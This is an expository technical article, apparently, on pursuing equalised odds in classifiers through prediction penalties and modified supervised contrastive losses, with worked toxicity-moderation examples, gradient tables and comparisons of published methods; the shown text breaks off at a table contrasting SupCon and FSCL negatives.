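# Equalised-Odds Penalties in Supervised Contrastive Training

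## Group disparity, equalised odds and supervised contrastive training

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as toxic and benign comments, or loan applicants who will and will not repay. Classifiers often make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Training adjusts the model to lower a number called the loss, so one remedy is to add a term to the loss that grows as the groups' error rates diverge. Such a term often targets equalised odds, the condition that the error rates match.

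Supervised contrastive training, a separate technique, teaches a neural network to place examples with the same label close together. Researchers have pursued equalised odds either by penalising the model's predictions, usually alongside the ordinary classification loss, or by rewriting the contrastive loss to include the condition. Experiments must determine whether either method narrows the gap without much loss of accuracy, and the results depend a good deal on how researchers measure the gap.

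### A toxicity classifier with unequal errors

Suppose a website runs a classifier that flags toxic comments, and someone checks its decisions on 1,500 comments. Of these, 1,000 mention one group of people (A) and 500 mention another (B), so a comment's group depends on whom it mentions. *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (Chi, Chang and colleagues, 2022) groups comments in a similar way in its toxicity experiments. Its sensitive attribute, the characteristic that defines the groups, is whether a comment mentions Black identity.

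| Group | Toxic comments | Of these, flagged | Benign comments | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 160 | 800 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 60 | 400 | 80 |

The true positive rate, the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, is 0.80 for group A and 0.60 for group B. The false positive rate, the share of benign comments that it flags, is 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B. A larger share of the abuse aimed at B therefore stays online, and a harmless comment about B is twice as likely to be removed as one about A. The overall accuracy of 84% does not reveal this disparity.

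Real services show far larger gaps. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services during 2024. On a partly machine-written test set of statements about minorities, Google's service had a false positive rate of 39% overall and up to 99% for some groups. Half of the set's 400 statements about Jewish people were toxic, but the service flagged 385.

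Differences like these have more than one possible cause. Hartmann and colleagues point out that comparing error rates assumes that the labels are correct and that statements about each group are equally hard to judge. So they also swapped identity words inside otherwise identical sentences. Scores still rose for most minorities, most strongly for LGBTQIA+ people, but the swap did not reproduce the large bias against Muslims that they had expected from Google's service. They suspect that other words that tend to appear in the same comments caused some of the errors.

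*When to Invoke* (2026) reports that large language models now do much of this work and, like older classifiers, score the same sentiment differently depending on which group it concerns. In its example, a model gives three scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.78, where a fair model would give nearly equal ones.

### Equalised odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave equalised odds its definition. A prediction Ŷ satisfies it when Ŷ is independent of the sensitive attribute S once the true label Y is known. For a yes-or-no label and two groups, this amounts to

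$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=A,\, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=B,\, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

The case y = 1 equates the true positive rates and y = 0 the false positive rates. The toxicity classifier fails both.

Equal opportunity, from the same paper, keeps only the case y = 1. It suits lending, where Y = 1 means a person would repay and the worry is that creditworthy people in one group get fewer loans. It suits moderation less well, because a classifier could catch abuse of both groups equally well, satisfying equal opportunity, and still delete harmless comments about group B at twice the rate of those about group A. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) chose equalised odds for a similar reason in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, since errors on positive and negative cases matter equally in their task.

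Demographic parity ignores the true label and requires only that the classifier flag the same share of each group. The toxicity classifier flags 240 of 1,000 comments about A, or 24%, and 140 of 500 about B, or 28%. It makes both kinds of error at a higher rate on comments about B, but the two shares differ by only 4 percentage points because the 40 toxic comments about B that it misses offset half of the 80 benign ones it wrongly flags.

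In the example, both groups have the same base rate (share of truly positive cases), since 20% of the comments about each are toxic. A perfect classifier would therefore meet all three conditions. If 200 of the 500 comments about group B were toxic instead, a base rate of 40%, a perfect classifier would flag 20% of A and 40% of B, which violates demographic parity. Flagging both groups at 20% would mean leaving 100 toxic comments about B online, and a rate of 40% for both would mean flagging 200 harmless comments about A. A perfect classifier still satisfies equalised odds, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group, whatever the base rates.

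Equalised odds and demographic parity also conflict for imperfect classifiers. Let both groups share a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, as equalised odds demands. In a group with base rate p, the flagged share is pt + (1 − p)f, which rearranges to f + p(t − f). If p differs between groups, the flagged shares can match only when t = f. A classifier with t = f flags toxic and benign comments equally often, so its output carries no information about whether a comment is toxic. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that the two constraints also had different effects in practice when applied to models after training. On a dataset of students, the equalised-odds constraint cut one model's equalised-odds gap by 64%, while the parity constraint cut its parity gap by only 9%. For another model, on medical survey data, the corresponding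 cuts were 12% and 81%.

Equalised odds requires only that the rates match between groups, so even a classifier that flags nothing satisfies it. A version of the toxicity classifier that performed as badly on group A as it does on group B, with rates of 0.60 and 0.20 for both, would also satisfy it. Mistakes about group A would double from 120 to 240, and nobody in group B would benefit. Closing a gap this way is called levelling down, and the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether it has happened.

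Hardt and colleagues proposed enforcing their condition after training, by setting different decision thresholds for different groups. That works only if the system has access to each person's group when it makes a decision. Chi and colleagues assume that developers know people's groups only during training, which rules out group-specific thresholds and means that any intervention has to happen during training.

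### One classifier, several gaps

To track progress, researchers reduce the distance from equalised odds to one number, the equalised-odds gap. They do not agree on the formula. Chi and colleagues take each group's distance from the overall rate, add these distances up over the groups, and do so for both rates:

$$\sum_{g} |\mathrm{TPR}_g - \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{overall}}| + \sum_{g} |\mathrm{FPR}_g - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{overall}}|$$

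In the toxicity example, the overall true positive rate is 220/300, or 0.733. Group A's rate differs from it by 0.067 and group B's by 0.133, which sum to 0.20. The overall false positive rate is 160/1,200, or 0.133, and the two groups' distances from it sum to 0.10. The gap is the total of these two sums, 0.30.

Park and colleagues average where Chi and colleagues add:

$$\operatorname{mean}_{\,y,\,c,\,\{s,s'\}} \; |P_{s}(C=c \mid Y=y) - P_{s'}(C=c \mid Y=y)|$$

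The mean runs over every true label y, every output c and every pair of groups. Among toxic comments, groups A and B differ by 0.20 in the share flagged and therefore also by 0.20 in the share passed. Among benign comments, both differences are 0.10. The mean of the four differences is 0.15, half the other figure for the same classifier on the same comments.

A third method is to take the larger of the two rate differences, 0.20 in this case. Fairlearn, a software library for measuring fairness, does this by default and can return their mean instead. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also takes the larger difference.

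With two groups and two labels a reader could at least convert between the first two formulas. The overall rate always lies between the two groups' rates, so the sum in the first formula is exactly twice the mean in the second. The conversion breaks as soon as a third group enters. Add a group C identical to A in size and in every rate:

| Formula | Groups A and B | Groups A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
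| Chi and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Park and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Fairlearn, default | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Nothing has changed for groups A and B, yet one gap rises, another falls and the last stays the same. The discrepancy is larger in tasks with many labels, because the first formula also sums over labels. If two papers use different formulas, gaps of 0.10 and 0.30 do not show which method is fairer.

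Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, listed nine ways that researchers in language processing combine results across groups and three ways they combine them across labels. They concluded that this variety had kept methods from being directly comparable, and they asked researchers to report the formula they used and the number of examples with each combination of label and group.

The cell sizes matter as much as the formula. The difference of 0.20 in true positive rate relies on only 100 toxic comments about group B, and if the comments are a random sample, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.09 to 0.31. Formulas that compare the most and least favoured groups are especially sensitive to tiny cells. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, one model trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, starts with an equalised-odds gap of 1.000,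 the worst possible value, but the gap is 0.296 when the very small groups are excluded.

### Cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss

A neural classifier has two parts. The encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, the representation, and a small classifier head turns the representation into a probability for each label. The standard way to train both is the cross-entropy loss, which for N examples is

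$$L_{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat{p}_i,$$

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the true label of example i. A toxic comment that the model calls toxic with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum. At probability 0.6 it adds 0.51, and at 0.1 it adds 2.30. The formula has no term for groups, and each example counts the same. Toxic comments about group B make up 100 of the 1,500 in the example, under 7%, so a model can do badly on them at little cost to its average.

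The supervised contrastive loss, SupCon for short, works on the representations directly. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced it in a form equivalent to this:

$$L_{sup} = -\sum_{i} \operatorname{mean}_{p \in P(i)} \log q_{ip}, \qquad q_{ip} = \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

Each example i in a training batch serves once as the anchor. Its vector zᵢ has length 1, so the dot product of two vectors measures their similarity, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. P(i) is the set of positives, the other examples with the anchor's label, and the remaining examples are negatives. The fraction qᵢₚ compares the anchor's similarity to one positive with its similarity to all other examples together, positives included. The logarithm turns a fraction near 1 into a loss near 0. The loss is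 averaged over the anchor's positives so that an anchor with many positives does not dominate. The temperature τ rescales the similarities before the comparison.

In this example, a batch contains four comments, one toxic and one benign about each of groups A and B. The anchor is the toxic comment about A, and the half-trained encoder has placed it nearer to the benign comment about A than to the toxic comment about B. The last two columns give each comment's share of the denominator.

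| Compared with the anchor | Role | Similarity | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, about B | positive | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Benign, about A | negative | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Benign, about B | negative | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |

The anchor's loss is −log 0.36 = 1.02 at temperature 1 and −log 0.12 = 2.13 at temperature 0.1. Each negative pushes on the anchor in proportion to its share. At temperature 0.1, almost all of the push comes from the benign comment about A, which the encoder confuses with the anchor. If training moves the similarities to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the loss at this temperature drops to about 0.0005. The full loss adds the losses of the other three anchors, calculated the same way.

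Khosla and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 and found that lower values help until the arithmetic becomes unstable. They put two altered copies of each image in the batch, so every anchor has at least one positive. A ResNet-50 network reached 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-labelling benchmark, with the average outside the logarithm, compared with 67.4% with it inside.

The gain over cross-entropy was much smaller. The best cross-entropy result with the same network and image augmentations was 78.2%. When the researchers transferred the trained networks to twelve other image datasets, the two losses performed about equally well.

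### One-stage and two-stage training

SupCon produces only representations, so making predictions also requires a classifier head. Khosla and colleagues first trained the encoder with SupCon, applying the loss to the output of a small extra network that they then discarded. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its representations with cross-entropy, which took as few as ten passes through the data. *Investigating Identity Signals in Conversational Facial Dynamics via Disentangled Expression Features* (2025) follows the same two-stage procedure, with a temperature of 0.07, to recognise people by their facial movements.

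One-stage training fits the encoder and the head together on a weighted mix of the two losses. Gunel, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning*, used

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_{CE} + \gamma\,L_{sup}$$

to adapt a language model to tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Their own symbol for the weight is λ. Chi and colleagues write γ and keep λ for the fairness weight, the number that multiplies a separate fairness term. The best settings in Gunel and colleagues' experiments were nearly always γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.3, so the contrastive part carried most of the weight. With only 20 labelled examples the mix beat plain cross-entropy by up to 10.7 percentage points.

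Gains of that size are not typical. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), adding a SupCon stage to an image model that had already gone through supervised training changed average precision by +0.0002, with a spread of 0.0096 across three runs. The supervised stages had already grouped the examples by label, which left little for SupCon to improve. An equalised-odds method that starts from SupCon may therefore not inherit an accuracy advantage, depending on how much labelled data there is and what training came before.

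Whether training has one stage or two also determines which parts of the model a fairness term can change. A penalty on predictions requires a classification head. In one-stage training the penalty can change the encoder as well as the head, but in two-stage training it can change only the head, because the encoder is frozen by then. A modified contrastive loss shapes the representation under either scheme. In two-stage training, however, the head usually learns from plain cross-entropy and can use any group information left in the frozen representation.

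Ordinary SupCon does nothing to remove information about the group. If most toxic comments in the training data are about group B, recognising the group helps the encoder tell an anchor's positives from its negatives. Park and colleagues proved, for an idealised dataset in which each label occurs more often with one group than with the others, that the loss falls as the representation contains more information about the group.

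## Adding an equalised-odds penalty to a model's predictions

A prediction penalty adds a gap between groups, computed on each training batch, to the loss. The gap must be differentiable for training, but every gap defined so far comes from counting decisions, which is not differentiable.

### Why counted error rates give no gradient

Training changes a network's weights in small steps. Each step computes how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. These rates together form the gradient.

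A counted error rate usually does not change when a score changes slightly. Suppose a classifier flags a comment when its score, the probability it gives to "toxic", exceeds 0.5. If a training step raises a toxic comment's score from 0.40 to 0.41, the classifier still misses the comment and the true positive rate stays the same, so the rate's derivative with respect to the score is zero. At a score of exactly 0.5 the rate jumps, so it has no derivative there.

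Researchers therefore replace the jump with a smooth function. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, list several, from the raw output itself to the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Most binary classifiers already end in a sigmoid or an equivalent, so the usual choice is to put the output probability where the decision was. For the cell of examples with label y and group g, the soft rate is the average probability of the positive label:

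$$r_{y,g} = \frac{1}{n_{y,g}} \sum_{i:\; y_i=y,\; g_i=g} p_i$$

Among positive examples this is a soft true positive rate, and among negative examples a soft false positive rate. For two groups, 0 and 1, the penalty adds up the two gaps:

$$R = |r_{1,0}-r_{1,1}| + |r_{0,0}-r_{0,1}|$$

*Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* (Naeem, 2026) uses this form of the penalty to compare an electrocardiogram network's predictions for male and female patients, averaging it over five diagnostic categories.

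An early soft-rate penalty, in *FNNC* (Padala and Gujar, 2018), divides by the number of people in the group instead of the number in the cell. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula. This divisor can penalise a classifier that satisfies equalised odds exactly. Suppose a classifier has false positive and false negative rates of 0.2 in both groups, while 20% of one group and 40% of the other are truly positive. Its false positives make up 16% of the first group and 12% of the second, and its false negatives 4% and 8%, so the formula gives a penalty of 0.08. Training to reduce this penalty would move the model away from equalised odds. The problem disappears if every cell has the same size, because the formula then gives exactly half of R.

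### Joining the penalty to the loss

The common form adds the penalty to the task loss, here cross-entropy, with a fairness weight λ:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda R$$

In *fairret*, a library of fairness penalties, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) relax a strict requirement that the model be fair into a sum of the task loss and λ times the penalty. If the penalty is zero only for fair models, the strict and relaxed problems coincide as λ grows without limit. At any finite λ, the trained model can still have some equalised-odds gap if that lowers the task loss.

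Hu, Iosifidis and colleagues (2020), in *FairNN*, use a mixture instead:

$$L_{cls} = (1-\beta)\,L_{CE} + \beta R$$

Dividing by 1 − β turns this into the first form, with λ = β/(1 − β). FairNN uses β = 0.2 on a census dataset and β = 0.4 on a bank's marketing data, which correspond to λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.67. The conversion is exact only when the loss has no other terms, and FairNN adds a separate loss for an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Raising β therefore weakens the classification loss relative to the autoencoder loss, while raising λ does not.

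Hu and colleagues define their error rates on predicted labels and do not explain how they obtain a gradient. Elsewhere they use the symbol for the predicted label to mean the predicted probability, so they probably use soft rates.

### The gradient on a batch of eight

Suppose a batch has two examples in each label-group cell. The positives score 0.9 and 0.7 in group 0, and 0.6 and 0.4 in group 1. The negatives score 0.2 and 0.2 in group 0, and 0.4 and 0.2 in group 1.

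The soft true positive rates are 0.8 and 0.5, a gap of 0.3. The soft false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.3, a gap of 0.1, so R is 0.4. The average cross-entropy is 0.384, and at λ = 0.5 the total loss is 0.384 + 0.2 = 0.584.

To find which way training moves each score, write the probability as p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), where ℓ is the logit, the raw number that the classifier head produces. The penalty's derivative has two factors. Changing one probability changes its cell's average by 1/n, where n is the size of the cell, and changing the logit changes the probability by p(1 − p). This gives

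$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \ell_i} = \pm\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial \ell_i} = \frac{p_i-y_i}{N},$$

where N is the batch size and yᵢ is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The sign on the left is plus for the group with the higher soft rate and minus for the other. Training moves each logit against the sign of its total derivative.

| Example | Score | Cross-entropy | Penalty × 0.5 | Total | Score moves |
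|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, group 0 | 0.9 | −0.0125 | +0.0225 | +0.010 | down |
| Positive, group 0 | 0.7 | −0.0375 | +0.0525 | +0.015 | down |
| Positive, group 1 | 0.6 | −0.0500 | −0.0600 | −0.110 | up |
| Positive, group 1 | 0.4 | −0.0750 | −0.0600 | −0.135 | up |
| Negative, group 0 (two) | 0.2 | +0.0250 | −0.0400 | −0.015 | up |
| Negative, group 1 | 0.4 | +0.0500 | +0.0600 | +0.110 | down |
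| Negative, group 1 | 0.2 | +0.0250 | +0.0400 | +0.065 | down |

Group 1 improves on every example, while group 0, the better-served group, gets worse on every example. Group 0's positives now score lower and its negatives score higher, although the classifier had all four right. R falls by the same amount whether group 1's average rises by 0.1 or group 0's drops by 0.1, so only the cross-entropy term favours raising group 1's average.

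For a positive in the better-served group, the penalty overrides cross-entropy once λ exceeds n/(Np), the cell's share of the batch divided by the score. This threshold is 0.28 for the example scored 0.9 and 0.36 for the one scored 0.7. So as λ grows, the penalty overrides cross-entropy first on confident, correct predictions, and it does so at a lower λ in small cells than in large ones. Below the threshold, it only slows group 0's improvement. In a real network, the scores don't move independently because all examples share the same weights, so a change that raises the scores of group 1's positives will often raise those of group 0's as well.

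Buyl and colleagues plotted gradients like these for demographic parity, using an income classifier they had trained without a penalty. The gradients followed the same pattern, lowering scores in the group with the higher positive rate and raising them in the other.

Training can also shrink the penalty by lowering every score. If it halved every score in the batch, the soft gaps would fall to 0.15 and 0.05, and the classifier would flag nobody. Buyl and colleagues guard against this by dividing each group's rate by the overall rate before comparing, so uniform shrinkage leaves their penalty unchanged.

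### Soft gaps and counted gaps

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags both positives in group 0, one of two in group 1, and no negatives. The gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates are 0.5 and 0, while the corresponding soft gaps are 0.3 and 0.1. So the penalty understates the true-positive gap, and part of its gradient goes toward reducing a difference in scores on negatives that affects no decision.

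The soft gap, which compares mean scores, can be zero even when the counted gap, which compares decision rates, is large. Suppose three positives in one group all score 0.6, and three in the other score 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4. Both averages are 0.6, so the soft gap is zero, but at a threshold of 0.5 the true positive rates are 1 and 1/3. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) likewise warns that, for its own demographic-parity penalty, equal mean scores do not imply equal decision rates and a lower penalty does not guarantee a lower counted gap.

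Soft and counted gaps agree better when scores lie close to 0 or 1. Khatti and colleagues state that, for demographic parity, if every score is within γ of 0 or 1 and the soft gap is at most ε, the counted gap is at most ε + γ. This bound is slightly too low. In the example with three people per group, γ is 0.4 and ε is nearly zero, yet the counted gap is 0.67. The correct bound is (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which also applies within each label. At γ = ε = 0.05, it limits the counted gap to about 0.105. For the batch of eight, whose scores include 0.4 and 0.6, it exceeds 1 and so places no limit on the gap.

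Multiplying the logits by a constant inside the penalty can bring the soft gaps closer to the counted ones. With a factor of 10, the soft gaps in the batch become 0.50 and 0.01, almost the counted values. But the gradient then nearly vanishes away from the threshold. The derivative of the probability falls from 0.24 to 0.17 for the positive at 0.6, but from 0.09 to about three billionths for the one at 0.9. Buyl and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the accuracy of the approximation and the quality of the gradient. Khatti and colleagues got better results with larger factors and had no trouble training, though they used a specialised optimiser that enforces a hard limit on the gap instead of adding the gap to the loss.

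### Other ways to penalise the gap

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, compare losses instead of probabilities. They compute the average cross-entropy in each cell and penalise its distance from the average for that label:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{y}\sum_{g} \left|L_{CE}^{y,g} - L_{CE}^{y}\right|$$

With two groups, the inner sum equals the difference between the two cells' losses. In the batch, this difference is 0.71 − 0.23 = 0.48 for positives and 0.37 − 0.22 = 0.14 for negatives. Shen and colleagues aim for equal true positive rates on every label, which is the same as equalised odds when there are two labels.

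Shen and colleagues show that their penalty works by reweighting. In plain cross-entropy, a cell's weight is its share of the batch. The penalty adds λ to the weight of the worse-served cell and subtracts λ from that of the better-served one. Each cell in the batch of eight has a weight of 0.25, so at any λ above 0.25 the better-served cells have negative weight and training increases their loss. On a dataset of short biographies, the gap rose from 12.8 points with the full penalty to 19.2 with only the half that lowers weights, and fell to 9.0 with only the half that raises them.

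Using losses also changes which examples the penalty affects most. A positive example with score p receives a push of p(1 − p)/n from the soft-rate penalty and (1 − p)/n from the loss gap. The soft-rate penalty therefore has almost no effect on the model's most confident mistakes. For a toxic comment that the model scores at 0.05, the push from the loss gap is twenty times larger.

Conditional mutual information measures how much a prediction reveals about a person's group once the true label is known. It is zero exactly when equalised odds holds. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, compute it separately for each label and add the results with chosen weights. For one label it is

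$$I = \sum_{g,\hat{y}} P(g,\hat{y}) \log \frac{P(g,\hat{y})}{P(g)\,P(\hat{y})},$$

and they estimate each probability from the batch, using output probabilities in place of counted decisions. The formula extends to any number of groups and labels without a list of pairwise comparisons.

In the batch of eight, the mutual information is 0.051 for positives and 0.007 for negatives. These values differ by a factor of nearly 8, while the soft gaps differ by a factor of 3, because mutual information grows roughly with the square of a small gap. Its gradient therefore shrinks as the gap closes. The gradient of an absolute difference keeps the same form until the gap changes sign, which can make the model overshoot back and forth. Monnier and colleagues define the equalised-odds version but test only three other fairness conditions.

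Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, also penalise conditional mutual information, approximated by correlations during training. However, they condition on features that a decision may legitimately use, such as a coding test for a programming job, instead of on the label. They object to equalised odds because, if the labels record biased past decisions, a model that perfectly reproduces the labels satisfies equalised odds but repeats the bias. This objection applies to every penalty in this section.

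The penalties so far reduce each cell to an average or a rate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compare whole distributions of scores. For two distributions p and q, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is

$$D_{CS}(p;q) = -\log \frac{\left(\int p(x)\,q(x)\,dx\right)^2}{\int p(x)^2dx \int q(x)^2dx}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The estimate from a batch compares every pair of scores using a kernel, a function that is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.2, the two groups of three that had equal averages but unequal true positive rates have a divergence of 1.02, whereas their soft gap is zero. The kernel width is an additional setting to choose.

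The objective Liu and colleagues write out compares the groups' scores without regard to the label, so it targets demographic parity. An equalised-odds version needs one divergence between the groups' scores among positives and another among negatives. They also prove that for Gaussian distributions the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference. A small Kullback-Leibler divergence therefore forces a small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, but the reverse does not follow, so the inequality does not guarantee the tighter control they claim.

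Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, designed a penalty for models that diagnose disease from scans. In each batch they look across all groups by age, sex and race, and pick the group whose positives have the lowest average probability. They then penalise any overlap between that group's positives and the negatives from all groups:

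$$M^{+} = \log\!\!\sum_{\text{all negatives}}\!\! e^{\ell_i} \;+\; \log\!\!\!\!\sum_{\text{worst group's positives}}\!\!\!\! e^{-\ell_i}$$

The first term smoothly approximates the highest logit among the negatives, and the second approximates minus the lowest logit among the positives. The penalty is max(M⁺, 0). A mirror-image penalty compares all positives with the negatives from the group whose negatives score highest. The two penalties have separate weights.

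Group 1 is the worst group for both terms in the batch of eight, and the terms equal 1.12 and 0.91. Their gradients only raise positive scores and lower negative scores, so this penalty never pushes a correct score the wrong way. But it no longer measures a gap between groups. It still penalises a classifier that performs equally badly on every group, because the positives and negatives overlap. The sums also grow with the number of examples. With 50 negatives and 5 positives in the worst group, the positives must be about 5.5 logit units above the negatives before the penalty reaches zero.

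| Penalty on the batch of eight | Positives | Negatives | Pushes group 0's correct scores the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-rate gap | 0.30 | 0.10 | yes |
| Gap between cell losses (Shen and colleagues) | 0.48 | 0.14 | yes |
| Conditional mutual information (Monnier and colleagues) | 0.051 | 0.007 | yes |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence within each label, width 0.2 (Liu and colleagues) | 1.42 | 0.22 | yes |
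| Worst-group margin (Kurian and colleagues) | 1.12 | 0.91 | no |

The penalty values differ by more than a factor of 20 on the same predictions, so a λ that suits one penalty is a poor guide to the right λ for another.

### Batches with an empty cell

Cross-entropy can be computed from a single example, but a gap between groups can't, and a batch with no examples from one label-group cell has no soft rate for that cell. This happens often. Mao and colleagues report that blond men make up only 1% of the images in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs used to predict hair colour. At that rate, a random batch of 64 contains no blond men 53% of the time. In the toxicity example, a random batch of 32 contains no toxic comments about group B 11% of the time.

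Naeem adds 10⁻⁷ to the denominator of each soft rate to prevent division by zero, so an empty cell has a rate of 0 instead of no rate. If a batch contains no women with hypertrophy and the men with hypertrophy have a soft rate of 0.8, the computed gap is 0.8. The penalty then lowers the men's correct scores without any evidence of how the model scores women with hypertrophy. Naeem trains with batches of 64, and 12.1% of the recordings show hypertrophy. If the condition is equally common in both sexes, about 4% of batches will have no men or no women with hypertrophy.

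Kurian and colleagues set a term to zero when the batch lacks the examples needed to compute it. This avoids the false gap, but rare cells influence training only occasionally. Padala and Gujar used batches of 500 or 1,000, which lowers the chance that a batch has no examples from a cell with 1% of the data to 0.7% or less.

Nearly empty cells inflate the penalty because it takes an absolute value, so random noise in either direction counts as a gap. Suppose two groups have the same true soft rate and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The measured gap will average about 0.16 with two examples per cell and about 0.03 with fifty. The penalty would still push a model that already satisfies equalised odds on every small batch, in a direction that changes at random.

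Choosing the batch more carefully helps. *Minimax AUC Fairness* (2022) samples from every label-group cell in proportion to its share of the data, and proves that the resulting gradients are correct on average for its ranking loss. The proof does not apply to an absolute gap, which remains noisy, and a very rare cell's quota can still round to zero. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) keeps adding examples until the batch has at least two from each group. This guarantees that the groups can be compared overall, but not within each label. The paper also proves that this method biases the estimate of the prediction loss, because a batch that grows until rare examples arrive tends to over-represent them.

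### Where the penalty can enter contrastive training

In one-stage training, the penalty can simply join the weighted mix of cross-entropy and SupCon:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_{CE} + \gamma\,L_{sup} + \lambda R$$

Chi and colleagues have a fairness term in the third position too, but theirs is contrastive, and they add no penalty on predictions.

The effect of a given λ depends on γ. Gunel and colleagues got their best results at γ = 0.9, which leaves cross-entropy with a weight of 0.1. This cuts the λ at which the penalty overrides cross-entropy on a correct prediction tenfold, from 0.28 to 0.028 for the positive scored at 0.9 in the batch of eight. The contrastive term partly counteracts this, since it pulls examples with the same label together whichever group they belong to. If it did so perfectly, all positives would have the same representation and therefore the same score, and R would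 be zero without any penalty.

In two-stage training, the penalty joins the head's loss in the second stage:

$$L_{head} = L_{CE} + \lambda R$$

When the encoder is frozen, training the head can change the weight on each feature and the boundary between the labels, but it cannot separate two examples that the encoder has mapped to the same point.

In the batch of eight, the distance between the average positive and the average negative score is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1. Equal soft rates on both labels require these distances to be the same. If the representation encodes the group, a linear head can shift all of group 1's logits up or down together, much like setting a separate threshold for each group. The best such shift increases group 1's distance only from 0.20 to 0.21. Unless the representation contains other features that separate group 1's positives from its negatives, the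 head can equalise the rates only by bringing group 0's distance down towards 0.2.

Often the representation does contain such features. Mao and colleagues trained a network on CelebA in the ordinary way, and its accuracy was 95% overall but only 27% in the worst cell. They then cut the hair out of the photographs, placed it on a grey background, and retrained only the last layer on 428 of these images, with equal numbers from every cell. On the other 28,872 hair images, accuracy in the worst cell was 86%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the hair-only images lack the face and background that may have misled the original model. But they show that the frozen encoder had learned to represent hair colour for every cell and that the original head had used it poorly.

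Mao and colleagues' full method retrains the last layer on balanced data with a fairness penalty. On ordinary CelebA photographs, it gave the best fairness results of the methods they compared but lost some accuracy. Balanced data also removes the fault in their formula's divisor. Shen and colleagues likewise trained only two small layers on top of frozen text encoders, and on tweets their penalty cut the gap in true positive rates from 40 points to 11. They left open whether also training the encoder would remove more of the bias it acquired in pretraining.

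## Building equalised odds into the contrastive loss

Contrastive methods pursue equalised odds in the representation instead of in the predictions. They try to give toxic comments about group A the same distribution in the representation as toxic comments about group B, and likewise for benign comments. If the distributions match exactly, any head that uses only the representation flags the same share of toxic comments in both groups and the same share of benign ones, so it satisfies equalised odds. *FairNet* (2025) sets out this argument, and Chi and colleagues build their theory on it. The converse does not hold, since a head can have equal error rates even when the representation separates the groups.

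### Eight comments under SupCon and FSCL

Suppose a batch has three toxic comments and one benign comment about group B, and one toxic and three benign comments about group A. Two altered copies of each of the eight comments give 16 vectors, so SupCon compares each anchor with the other 15. The fair supervised contrastive loss (FSCL) of Park and colleagues keeps SupCon's positives but takes negatives only from the anchor's own group.

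| Anchor | Positives (both losses) | Negatives under SupCon | Negatives under FSCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, A | 1 toxic A, 6 toxic B | 6 benign A, 2 benign B | 6 benign A |
| Toxic, B | 2 toxic A, 5 toxic B | 6 benign A, 2 benign B | 2 benign B |
| Benign, A | 5 benign A, 2 benign B | 2 toxic A, 6 toxic B | 2 toxic A |
| Benign, B | 6 benign A, 1 benign B | 2 toxic A, 6 toxic B | 6 toxic B |

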